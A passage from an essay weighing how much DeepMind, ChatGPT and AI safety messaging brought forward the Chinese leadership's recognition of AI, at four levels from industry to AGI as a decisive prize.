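| AI as one industry among many | Yes | Not noticeably |
| AI as a national priority | Almost certainly | By several months through AlphaGo, or at most a year or two |
| General AI as a stated research aim | Probably | By up to three years through ChatGPT, for the national government |
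| AGI as a near and decisive prize | Unknown, since the leaders probably do not hold this view | Still open |

The first level needs little discussion because Xi was already quoting robot sales forecasts in 2014. At the second level, any influence almost certainly came through DeepMind. It cannot have brought China's recognition forward by long, because other evidence of AI's progress was arriving so quickly.

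The third level is less certain. Beijing's city government was funding general AI research by 2021, and scientists such as Zhu Songchun had their own reasons to promote it, so general AI would probably have entered a national plan eventually. But the Politburo first mentioned it five months after ChatGPT came out. If OpenAI brought ChatGPT forward by two years, and its founders would not have founded it without their fear of AI, the safety community may have brought this step forward by almost two years.

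At the fourth level, nobody yet knows whether China's leaders would adopt the belief on their own, so messaging might affect both whether and when they do. An American model that visibly improved itself would probably convince them faster than any essay. If one is likely to appear within two years, warnings published now can bring the belief forward by two years at most. Those would also be the last years to prepare for AGI, so losing even part of them could do more harm than bringing the belief forward by a longer period would have done in 2016.
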